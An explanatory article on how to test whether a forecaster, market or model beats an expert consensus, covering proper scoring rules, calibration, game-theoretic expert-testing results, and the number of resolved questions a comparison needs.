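# Testing whether a forecaster beats expert consensus when records are short and shocks are rare

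## What it means to beat a consensus

Forecast evaluation is the branch of statistics that compares predictions with what later happened. Its methods developed in weather forecasting, and people now use them to settle recurring disputes over whether a newcomer predicts better than recognised experts. Many current examples involve prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price of a one-dollar contract can serve as a probability. Kalshi (2025), an American prediction market, announced in December that it had outperformed Wall Street's inflation forecasts by 40%, and by more in "shocks", the months when those forecasts missed badly. The claim was based on a record from February 2023 to mid-2025 (Fortune, 2026). Only a few of those roughly thirty months can have been shocks.

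Whether a short record can show that a forecaster beats the consensus depends first on which consensus is the benchmark. A consensus is the mean or median forecast of a group of experts, such as the economists a news agency surveys before a data release. The challenger is the forecaster, market or model said to be more accurate.

### Why a consensus is hard to beat

A consensus forecast is harder to beat than most of the individual forecasts in it. Suppose three economists forecast annual inflation of 2.1%, 2.3% and 2.5%, and the figure comes out at 2.4%. Their squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.037. Their mean forecast is 2.3%, with a squared error of 0.01. The gap of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts around their mean, and the same relation holds for any panel and any outcome. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds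 to forecast economic indicators*, state the identity that the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average for its members. The median is at least as accurate as half the panel or more, because whichever side of it the outcome falls on, every forecast at the median or on the other side is at least as far off.

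The same is true of probabilities. In their teaching notes *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show that the average of several forecasts scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, under both of the probability scores defined below.

But averaging can reduce error only so far. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) show that if forecasters' errors all have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the average of k forecasts has an expected squared error of (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ). When ρ is 0.5, averaging five forecasters cuts this error to 60% of a single forecaster's, averaging twenty cuts it to 52.5%, and no number of them gets it below 50%. The remaining error is common to all the forecasters because they read the same data and use similar models.

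A challenger who beats a typical economist may only be steadier than one person working alone. A market price pools the views of many traders, so comparing it with individual economists gives only the market the benefit of averaging. To beat the consensus of a large panel, a challenger has to avoid errors that the experts share.

### Three ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier devised it in 1950 as a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The proof takes one line. Let the event have probability q and let the forecaster state p. The expected score is

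q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. Nobody can remove the second term, since even someone who knows q can't know the outcome. Statisticians call this kind of score proper because a forecaster who wants the best expected score should state exactly what she believes.

Plausible-looking scores can fail this test. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, mentions the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with higher values better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and states a probability of p expects a score of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is largest at p = 1, so she does best by claiming certainty.

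The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also proper, and lower is again better, but it is much more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between small probabilities given to events that happen. If one forecaster gives such an event 1% and another gives it 5%, their Brier scores differ by 0.08, about the same as the gap between 60% and 70%. Their log scores (with natural logarithms) differ by 1.61, about ten times the gap between 60% and 70%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a wrong zero as "an unforgivable sin". They also point out that two proper scores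 can rank the same forecasters in different orders. The choice of score may well determine which forecaster ranks higher when a record contains a few big surprises.

Both of these scores require probabilities. For forecasts of a number, such as next month's inflation rate, the usual measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss. If a consensus misses by 0.10 percentage points on average, a challenger with a 40% lower MAE misses by 0.06. The MAE does not measure how well a forecaster judged the uncertainty in the number.

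### Winning, having an edge and being calibrated

The table below shows an invented record. In each of five months, the consensus and a challenger both gave a probability that monthly inflation would exceed 0.3%. The score difference is the consensus's Brier score minus the challenger's, so a positive number means the challenger did better.

| Month | Consensus | Challenger | Above 0.3%? | Consensus's score | Challenger's score | Score difference |
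|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| February | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| March | 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 | +0.12 |
| April | 30% | 40% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| May | 10% | 30% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.49 | +0.32 |
| Average | | | | 0.238 | 0.188 | +0.050 |

The challenger won, with an average score about a fifth lower than the consensus's. But it did worse in three months out of five, and it would have lost without May, when both forecasters thought the event unlikely but the challenger gave it a somewhat higher probability.

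The difference is better to report than the fifth, because *Forecasting* lists the percentage improvement on a baseline's Brier score among the scores that are not proper. If the ratio is taken question by question, a challenger that agrees with a consensus of 20% would minimize the expected ratio of its score to the consensus's by stating about 1.5%. The plain difference gives the challenger no reason to misstate its belief, because nothing it states can change the consensus's score.

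A challenger can win on the record without having an edge, which is the expected score difference, the value the average difference would approach over a very long run of similar questions. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) similarly distinguishes a forecast's score against the outcomes from its loss against the events' actual probabilities, which nobody observes. From the formula above, if the consensus states c, the challenger states p and the true probability is q, the edge on that question is (c − q)² − (p − q)².

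If the consensus's five probabilities were exactly right, the challenger's edge would be −0.022 per question. It would be the worse forecaster, but it would come out ahead on 42% of such five-month records if the months are independent. If the challenger's probabilities were exactly right instead, its edge would be +0.022, less than half its 0.050 lead in the table, so most of that lead is luck in either case.

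Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, put the question as how much of a score difference one can attribute to chance, and their opening illustration lends itself to the point. They list probabilities for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series from the website FiveThirtyEight, from betting odds, and from an imaginary fan of the Washington Nationals who gives his team 60% to 80% in every game. The Nationals won four of the seven. Working out the Brier scores, the fan gets 0.274, the betting odds 0.295 and FiveThirtyEight 0.302. Nobody should conclude that loyalty is a forecasting method. (A constant 50% would have beaten all three.)

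Calibration is a separate property. As Dimitriadis and colleagues define it, a forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability p happen in 100p percent of cases, so events given 30% happen 30% of the time. In the table, the challenger said 30% twice, and the event happened once. That is a rate of 50%, but two cases are too few to distinguish 50% from 30%.

Even perfect calibration would not amount to an edge. If inflation exceeds the level in three of ten months, a forecaster who says 30% every month is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 80% before each of the three high months and 20% before each of the other seven. She is badly calibrated, since her 80% events always happened and her 20% events never did, but she scores 0.04 because she has resolution, the ability to tell the months apart. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier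 score equals the uncertainty of the questions plus miscalibration minus resolution. That is 0.21 + 0 − 0 for the first forecaster and 0.21 + 0.04 − 0.21 for the second.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a proposed benchmark that scores AI systems against market prices, applies the split to the score difference. The uncertainty term is the same for both sides and drops out, so a challenger can gain on the consensus only through better resolution or better calibration. Improving calibration can require no knowledge of the subject. In an example from Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, 95 forecasters say 99% and five say 50%, giving a mean of 96.55%. If the 95 are right, a challenger who only moves the consensus forecast a little further from 50% will have a real edge over it.

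### What a significance test reports

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the claimant wants to refute. When the claim is that a forecaster beats the consensus, the natural null hypothesis is that the forecaster's edge is zero. In the five-month example, the edge would be zero if the true probability each month lay halfway between the two forecasts (65% in January, 25% in February, and so on).

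The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as favourable to the challenger as the one observed. Under those halfway probabilities, and with independent months, a lead of 0.050 or more occurs 29% of the time, so the p-value is 0.29. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and this one is well above that. The calculation assumes that the challenger has no edge, so the p-value can't be the probability that this is true, although people often misread it that way.

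A large p-value does not show that the edge is zero either, because the test may have low power, meaning a low probability of detecting an edge of a given size if it exists. In this example, the challenger's average lead must be at least 0.13 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires at least four of the five outcomes, including March and May, to favor it. Even if the challenger's probabilities were exactly right, it would pass the test only about 7% of the time, so failing to reach significance on five questions is almost no evidence about whether it has an edge.

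A passing record would also exaggerate the forecaster's edge. That perfect forecaster's true edge is 0.022, but any record good enough to pass would show a lead about six times as large. The solution is to test on more questions, and halving the edge quadruples the number needed.

### The conditions of a fair comparison

No test can rescue a comparison in which the two sides faced different tasks.

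A challenger and the consensus have to be compared on the same questions. Someone who knows the true probabilities expects a Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, so a challenger can improve its average just by choosing easier questions. Comparing scores question by question prevents this, but the challenger can still gain an advantage if it may skip questions on which it expects to do badly. The organisers should therefore fix the list of questions beforehand. They can also enter the consensus probability wherever the challenger abstains, which makes the score difference on that question zero.

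The forecasts being compared must date from the same moment. A market keeps trading after a survey of economists closes, so its last price can reflect later news. *Foresight Arena* uses the market price at the submission deadline for the competing systems as its benchmark probability.

Information is harder to equalise. A challenger that sees the consensus before forecasting can copy it and adjust it where it can do better. A lead won this way is real, and useful to anyone who can consult both, but it shows only that the challenger adds something to the experts, not that users could do without them. To support that stronger claim, the challenger would at least have to forecast without seeing the survey.

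Finally, both sides need to know in advance what will count as the outcome. Statistical agencies revise many of their figures, and an analyst who sees both the first release and the revision before deciding which to use can choose the winner. For the same reason, the scoring rule, the closing date of the record and the definition of a shock should also be fixed in advance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have each competitor publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts before the deadline and reveal the forecasts afterwards, so that nobody can alter them. They take the outcomes from a source that the organisers do not control.

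## What mathematical theory says about testing experts

Announcing the rules in advance stops an analyst from choosing the winner afterwards, but it also tells the forecaster exactly what she must do to pass. Since the 1990s, game theorists have asked whether someone who knows nothing about a subject could use this information to pose as an expert. If the tester examines a single forecaster, such a person can pass almost any test that uses only her forecasts and the outcomes. Comparing two forecasters works much better, but it answers a narrower question.

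In the standard setting, a forecaster states the probability of rain each day and then sees whether it rained. An informed expert knows the correct probability given everything that has happened so far, while an ignorant one knows only what has happened. The tester sees the forecasts and the weather but knows no meteorology.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A very weak test compares the forecaster's average probability of rain with the share of days on which it rained. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a rule that lets a forecaster pass this test even if she knows nothing about the chance of rain. She says 50% on the first day. After that, she says 100% if her forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% if they add up to more. This means she predicts with certainty that yesterday's weather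 will repeat, and the sum of her forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than half a day. After 30 days, her average forecast is within 1.7 percentage points of the frequency of rain, regardless of the weather.

A calibration test is harder to pass, because it checks each stated probability separately. If rainy and dry days alternate, the rule above fails badly, since every day she gives a 100% chance of rain turns out dry. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treated the problem as a game against Nature, game theorists' name for whatever produces the outcomes. A forecaster who doesn't randomise can lose this game. Suppose it rains whenever she gives rain a probability below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Her forecasts will then be miscalibrated however much experience she gains.

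Things change if she draws her forecast at random and Nature has to settle the weather before seeing the draw. A simplified game with only two forecasts shows why. She says either "low", meaning that the chance of rain is at most half, or "high", meaning that it is at least half. She keeps two tallies:

- the excess, which is the number of rainy "low" days minus half of all "low" days;
- the shortfall, which is half of all "high" days minus the number of rainy "high" days.

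She is calibrated if neither tally is large compared with the number of days. She can safely say "low" when the excess is zero or negative, and "high" when the shortfall is zero or negative. When both are positive, she says "low" with probability shortfall/(excess + shortfall).

If the excess is 3 and the shortfall is 1, she says "low" with probability 1/4, and the squares of the tallies add up to 10. If it rains, there is a 1/4 chance that the excess rises to 3.5, which makes the sum 13.25, and a 3/4 chance that the shortfall falls to 0.5, which makes it 9.25. The expected sum is 10.25. If it stays dry, the two possible sums are 7.25 and 11.25, with the same expected sum, so it doesn't matter which weather Nature chooses. The expected sum (counting only positive tallies) grows by at most a quarter a day, so after T days a tally is typically no larger than √T/2, which is 5 days out of 100,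 or 50 out of 10,000.

The full theorem covers any finite scale of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Foster and Vohra (2011) prove it indirectly in a later survey, *Calibration*. If Nature had to reveal its plan first, including any probabilities it used, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest value on the scale and be nearly calibrated in the long run. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that going second brings no advantage when both sides can randomise. So even a forecaster who doesn't know the plan must have some randomised rule that does about as well against every sequence of weather. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the best such rules can achieve in general is a calibration error that shrinks like 1/√T,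 as in the two-forecast game.

### Why a cleverer test does not help

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem extends well beyond calibration. His theorem, set out in Foster and Vohra's survey, covers any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and passes an informed expert with a probability of at least 95%, whatever process produces the outcomes. A forecaster who knows only the test can randomise her forecasts so that she passes with a probability of at least 95% on every possible sequence of outcomes.

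An ignorant forecaster can pass mainly because the tester has promised to pass anyone who gives the true probabilities, with at most a 5% risk of error. With a single forecast, the tester can never fail someone who says 50%, because if 50% is correct, each outcome is far more likely than 5%. With five forecasts there are 32 possible sequences of outcomes. If 50% is correct every time, each sequence has a probability of 3.1%, so the tester can fail a record of five 50% forecasts on at most one of them. An ignorant forecaster who always says 50% will therefore pass unless that sequence occurs. By sometimes giving other forecasts, she can keep her risk of failing at 5% or less whichever sequence occurs.

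For longer records, the proof again uses the minimax theorem. Foster and Vohra suggest that the deeper reason is that a lottery over possible processes is itself a process. If Nature had a random plan that could defeat the forecaster, the forecaster could use that plan's probabilities as her forecasts, and the tester would have to pass them.

Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to testers who can wait as long as they like before rejecting anyone. They assume that the forecaster knows which test she faces, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several. They also assume that the test is future-independent: its verdict depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. If such a test passes an informed expert with a high probability, 1 − ε, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as she likes. Their result also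 covers stricter calibration tests, such as those that check even-numbered days or days after rain separately. Shmaya showed in 2008 that even a tester who could see an infinite record would do no better, provided the test meets a mild technical condition.

A tester can get around these theorems by requiring the expert to provide a complete theory at the start, stating what she would predict after every possible history. Tests then exist that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass, and *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one. Such tests are of little use for judging a prediction market, because its price gives the probability of the next inflation figure but doesn't show what the price would have been if inflation had taken a different path.

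### Restricting what an expert may claim

A tester can also screen out ignorant forecasters by giving up the guarantee that an informed expert will pass whatever the true probabilities are. Suppose everyone accepts that the chance of rain is never between 40% and 60%. The tester can require forecasts outside that range and count how often the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs. In the long run, an informed expert will be right at least 60% of the time, while an ignorant one can't guarantee more than half, because any strategy is right exactly half the time when averaged over all possible sequences. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their theorem doesn't extend to cases like this, where the tester has ruled out a range in the middle. It still holds if the tester only confines the probabilities to one interval, say 20% to 80%, because the forecaster can hedge between the extremes.

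Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein propose a less artificial restriction, described in Foster and Vohra's survey. They allow only processes that a forecaster can learn from data, eventually well enough that new evidence barely changes her view of the distant future. The expert names a date by which she will have learned enough to predict later frequencies sharply, and the tester checks whether she does.

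Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, instead assumes that the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely. A test can then separate informed experts from ignorant ones with high probability under those beliefs. However, the test rejects informed experts in cases where the tester would soon have learned the truth without them.

### Strategic forecasters in practice

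*Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015), a survey of this literature, describes its subject as "strategic hypothesis testing". The word "strategic" matters because, as Olszewski and Sandroni say, ordinary testing is unproblematic when forecasters report honestly. An economist who tells a news agency what inflation she expects next month is probably not randomising to defeat an evaluator, and a market price isn't one person's choice.

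Some of the strategies may also be impossible to carry out. The proofs show that a passing strategy exists, but not necessarily one that a person or a computer could use. Fortnow and Vohra, whose result the survey reports, devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if she could factor large numbers, a problem with no known efficient solution.

The impossibility theorems are therefore a weak reason to suspect any particular economist or market of fraud, but a much better reason to discount calibration as evidence of expertise, because calibration is easy to achieve. When conditions are stable, a forecaster can achieve it without even randomising, like the one in the earlier example who said 30% every month.

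Strategic behaviour is also more likely where money depends on a known measure. Foster and Vohra give the example of fund managers whom investors judge by the Sharpe ratio, which relates returns to their volatility. With the right derivatives, a manager can look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a very large loss. A forecaster could similarly treat rare shocks as impossible and hope that none occurs before the record ends.

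### Comparing two forecasters

Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. The other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, so either would pass a calibration test alone, but comparing the probabilities they gave to the observed weather distinguishes them. After ten days, that weather has probability 1 under the first forecaster's forecasts and 1/1,024 under the second's, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1.

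A likelihood ratio is the product of the probabilities one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the same product for the other forecaster. In the five-month inflation example above, the consensus gave the outcomes probabilities of 70%, 80%, 60%, 70% and 10%, which multiply to 0.0235. The challenger's probabilities multiply to 0.0605, so the ratio is 2.6 to 1 in the challenger's favour. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between their total log scores.

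This ratio is very hard to manipulate. Suppose the consensus's probability q for the next event is correct and the challenger states p. With probability q the event happens, which multiplies the challenger's ratio by p/q. Otherwise the ratio changes by a factor of (1 − p)/(1 − q). The expected factor is

q × p/q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

No choice of p, random or otherwise, gives the challenger an expected gain. Someone testing a single forecaster has to check whether the forecaster's record is compatible with some possible truth, and it nearly always is. With two forecasters, the tester only has to compare how well their probabilities fit the outcomes, and an ignorant forecaster can't prepare for informed forecasts she hasn't seen.

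Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true process, then with high probability either the likelihood ratio identifies her or the other expert's forecasts were close to hers. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, reached a similar conclusion by extending calibration. Their test would examine, for example, all the months in which one forecaster gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the disagreement recurs indefinitely, at least one forecaster must fail. An informed expert always passes in the long run, while an ignorant one fails unless the true process belongs to a set that is topologically small, though not necessarily improbable.

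*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) sets out conditions that a good comparison of forecasters should meet. The ranking should ignore who the forecasters are, and it should give a forecaster some chance of coming out ahead when events occur that she thought much more likely than her rival did. It should also be "error-free", which limits how often the test strongly favors one forecaster when the other is right. Essentially only one method meets all these conditions. It ranks each forecaster by her share of the combined likelihood, which in the inflation example is 72% for the challenger and 28% for the consensus. If the consensus's probabilities were correct, the probability that the challenger's share settles above 95% would be at most 1 in 19. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version only names whoever is ahead, and Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that it is not error-free.

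### What a comparison leaves open

The winner of a comparison may still be wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the likelihood ratio is about 135 to 1 in favour of 60%. This is strong evidence that 60% is the better forecast, but not that it is right. Olszewski and Sandroni, as reported in Foster and Vohra's survey, showed that two forecasters who don't know the truth can both produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify a forecaster who does.

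This is less of a problem for a claim to beat the consensus, which is only about relative accuracy. But the choice of score matters more when the forecaster and the consensus are both wrong, because the Brier score and the log score can then rank them differently, even in the long run. The likelihood ratio always gives the same ranking as the log score.

A comparison also can't separate forecasters who rarely disagree. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows that a tester who wants never to prefer the wrong forecaster must sometimes declare the result inconclusive, even with an infinite record. If two forecasters differ on one event and agree on everything afterwards, the later outcomes can't be used to tell which of them was right. A challenger who sees the consensus before forecasting can exploit this by staying close to the consensus.

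Even when the disagreements are real, the tester may need many of them. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that, for any chosen level of confidence, some fixed number of clear disagreements is enough to identify an informed forecaster, whoever the two forecasters are, but their theorem does not guarantee that this number is small. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 40% every month and the other says 30%. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio then grows by an average of 0.023 a month, so the ratio would take about 130 months, or nearly eleven years, to reach 19 to 1.

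## How many resolved forecasts a comparison needs

Telling which of two forecasters is better can take eleven years when they differ by ten percentage points, and such waits are normal. A proper score favours the true probability only in expectation, and evaluators have a limited number of outcomes. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) make this point about forecasts of several related quantities at once. They found that common scoring rules often failed to detect quite basic errors in such forecasts. For yes/no questions, a short calculation gives the number of outcomes a comparison needs.

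### Why a lead is so noisy

Suppose 51 unrelated events each have a 45% chance of happening. The challenger says 45% every time, which is correct, and the consensus says 55%. Whenever an event happens, the consensus's Brier score is better by 0.10, and whenever one doesn't, the challenger's is better by 0.10. The challenger therefore loses if 26 or more of the events happen, which has a probability of 24%. With 201 events, it still loses 8% of the time. The example comes from a reader's comment on *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (2023), a simulation published in the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that under any scoring rule, if two forecasters each repeat a single probability, the difference between their scores depends only on the share of events that happened.

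The general case takes two lines of algebra. Let the consensus state c and the challenger p, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score difference is

(c − x)² − (p − x)² = c² − p² − 2(c − p)x.

Only the last term depends on the outcome. If the event's true probability is q, the variance of x is q(1 − q), so the variance of the score difference is

4q(1 − q)(c − p)².

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove this for their benchmark, and MacKay (2025) reaches the same formula in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring. When q is near 50%, the standard deviation on one question is the gap between the two forecasts. MacKay adds that 4q(1 − q) is never more than 1, so an evaluator can bound the standard deviation without knowing the true probabilities. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is at most the typical gap divided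 by √n.

This noise would be far greater if the two forecasters answered different questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compares seven AI models, attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model, although seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely. Scoring both forecasters on the same questions cancels most of the variation. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the consensus is off by 10 points, comparing averages from two separate sets of questions takes more than ten times as many questions in each set as scoring both forecasters on one shared set.

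### From the noise to the sample size

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires the challenger's average lead to be at least 1.645 standard errors. For the challenger to clear that bar 80% of the time, its edge has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in all. These multiples come from the normal distribution, which the average difference approaches as questions accumulate, as *Evaluating probability forecasts* proves. Solving for the number of questions gives

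n = 2.487² × 4q(1 − q)(c − p)² / edge².

If the challenger is exactly right, its edge is (c − p)², and the formula becomes

n ≈ 6.2 × 4q(1 − q)/(c − p)².

| Gap between the forecasts | Edge if the challenger is exactly right | Questions needed when q is near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 155 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 620 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,500 |

At one question a month, 620 questions take more than fifty years. (The factor 4q(1 − q) is smaller for improbable events, but so, usually, are the gaps.)

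When the gaps vary from question to question, their squares have to add up to about 6.2. In the invented inflation record, the five squared gaps add up to 0.11. If we use the challenger's actual probabilities instead of 50%, that record would have to continue in the same way for about 220 months, or eighteen years, to give the test 80% power.

For the pair who said 40% and 30%, the formula gives about 590 months, against the 130 months it took for the likelihood ratio to reach 19 to 1. The gap arises partly because 130 months is enough for a typical record, so roughly half of all records won't have reached that ratio by then. More importantly, the likelihood ratio compares a true probability of exactly 40% with one of exactly 30%. A test for an edge has to rule out an edge of zero, which the challenger would have if the true probability were 35%. Distinguishing 40% from 35% takes about four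 times as many questions as distinguishing it from 30%.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov present their own table of how many predictions it takes to detect a given edge. They assume independent questions with a true probability of 50%, a gap of 15 points between the challenger and the market price, and the same significance level and power. Detecting an edge of 0.02 then takes 348 predictions, and detecting 0.01 takes 1,392. With this gap, a challenger who forecast exactly 50% would have an edge of 0.0225, so even an edge of 0.02 requires a forecast within a percentage point of the true probability. The larger edges in the table require a badly mistaken market. Detecting an edge of 0.10 takes only 14 predictions, but with a 15-point gap, that edge means the market price was 91% and the challenger's forecast was 76% when the true probability was 50%.

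In their table, halving the edge quadruples the number of predictions needed only because the gap stays fixed. If the challenger is exactly right, the noise shrinks along with the edge, so halving the edge only doubles the number.

They expect real edges over a busy market to be between 0.01 and 0.03, and they recommend at least 140 predictions before drawing conclusions about rankings. By their own formula, 140 predictions are enough to reliably detect only edges above 0.03, so 140 seems far too few.

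*Foresight Arena* also has a leaderboard that names real AI models. Its numbers come from a simulation, although the introduction describes all the results as records from the live system. In the simulation, three agents base their forecasts on the true probabilities instead of the market price. After 350 predictions, they lead the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of these leads is significant.

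The paper's advice on getting more out of a short record needs correcting too. Its variance formula implies that the standard error grows as an agent departs further from the market, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that it shrinks. Bold forecasts help, provided they are right, because the edge grows faster than the standard error. Scoring only the questions on which an agent clearly disagrees with the market, as they also suggest, would raise the average edge but can't increase the sum of the squared gaps between the agent's forecasts and the market's. A challenger whose small disagreements are as well founded as its large ones would therefore gain no statistical power.

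### Simulated tournaments

In practice, probabilities vary across questions, and so does the size of a forecaster's error. Nikos Bosse's simulation for the Metaculus Journal allows for both. Each of its 1,000 runs draws 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and then draws the outcomes. One forecaster states the true probabilities. Four others add random noise to the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Bosse used log odds because a move from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much larger change of mind than a move from 50% to 55%. At a noise level of 0.5, the forecasts are off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

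Bosse then applied a paired t-test, a standard test of whether an average difference is zero, to the log scores. With 100 questions, the test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of runs, and the forecaster with half as much noise did so in about 24%. For the same set-up, the variance formula predicts similar rates for the Brier score. It also implies that, with 100 questions, the test would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the forecaster who is 6.5 points off.

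*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) compares pairs of forecasters who each state probabilities a fixed distance from the truth, randomly above or below it. Over 100 questions, a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points has a 78% chance of outscoring one who is off by 15, and a 92% chance of outscoring one who is off by 20.

Those comparisons are between two forecasters named beforehand. When Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants, whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The best contestants make nearly identical forecasts, so their scores barely differ. Among the many who are moderately wrong, a few happen to err in the direction of the outcomes and so outscore them. The effect is weaker when no contestant comes close to the true probabilities, and Aldous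 concedes that his simulations assume independent errors, which real contestants don't have. Still, a challenger who attracts attention by winning a large tournament should be tested on new questions.

MacKay used this reasoning to conclude that he had probably been lucky to win his mathematics department's contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He beat a colleague who had submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds by an average of 0.002 per match. His rule of thumb is that if two forecasters typically differ by 10 points, their scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before it becomes implausible that they are equally good.

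### Correlated questions

All of these sample sizes assume independent questions. Related questions contain less information. The formula for averaging forecasters who share errors applies here too, so the average of n score differences with variance s² and pairwise correlation r has variance (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent differences would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

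m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation between score differences | 50 questions count as | 500 questions count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 46 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However many questions the organisers add, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation between questions. A 20-point gap requires an effective sample of 155 questions, so r has to be below 0.0065. This rules out most collections of questions with a common cause, such as forecasts of several AI benchmarks that tend to improve together.

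Correlation between questions reduces the effective sample size less when it is confined to small groups. If 50 questions form ten unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group, they count as about 23 independent questions. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of language models, account for this by estimating the correlation within each group from the scores. If the scores in a group always move together, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, every question counts in full.

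In 2024, Metaculus gave an example of correlated questions from its own site, where it had asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before the end of the year. Many countries would report cases if the disease spread, and few would if it stayed contained. Metaculus gives related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three such questions get a weight of 0.5 each and together count as 1.5 questions, which amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5. Metaculus admits that the choice of weights is partly subjective.

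Weighting the questions moved one of Metaculus's own bots from 13th to 6th among the competing bots, because the three questions about geomagnetic storms on which it had done badly now together counted as only 1.5 questions. At that stage, a bot that had answered everything shared a weighted total of 47 questions with a panel of professional forecasters. The 95% confidence interval for the best bot's average lead over the professionals ran from −14 to 28 points on Metaculus's scale. Metaculus remarked that there was far more noise than most people, including its own staff, would expect.

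The correlation in the formula is between score differences, which can differ considerably from the correlation between outcomes. A challenger that gives mpox a higher probability than the consensus in all 15 countries will win almost everywhere if the disease spreads and lose almost everywhere if it doesn't. If the challenger is higher in some countries and lower in others, a general outbreak helps it on some questions and hurts it on others, so the effective sample is larger. When a challenger's forecasts all express one idea, such as that inflation will be higher than economists think, additional questions about the same month provide very little extra evidence of its skill.

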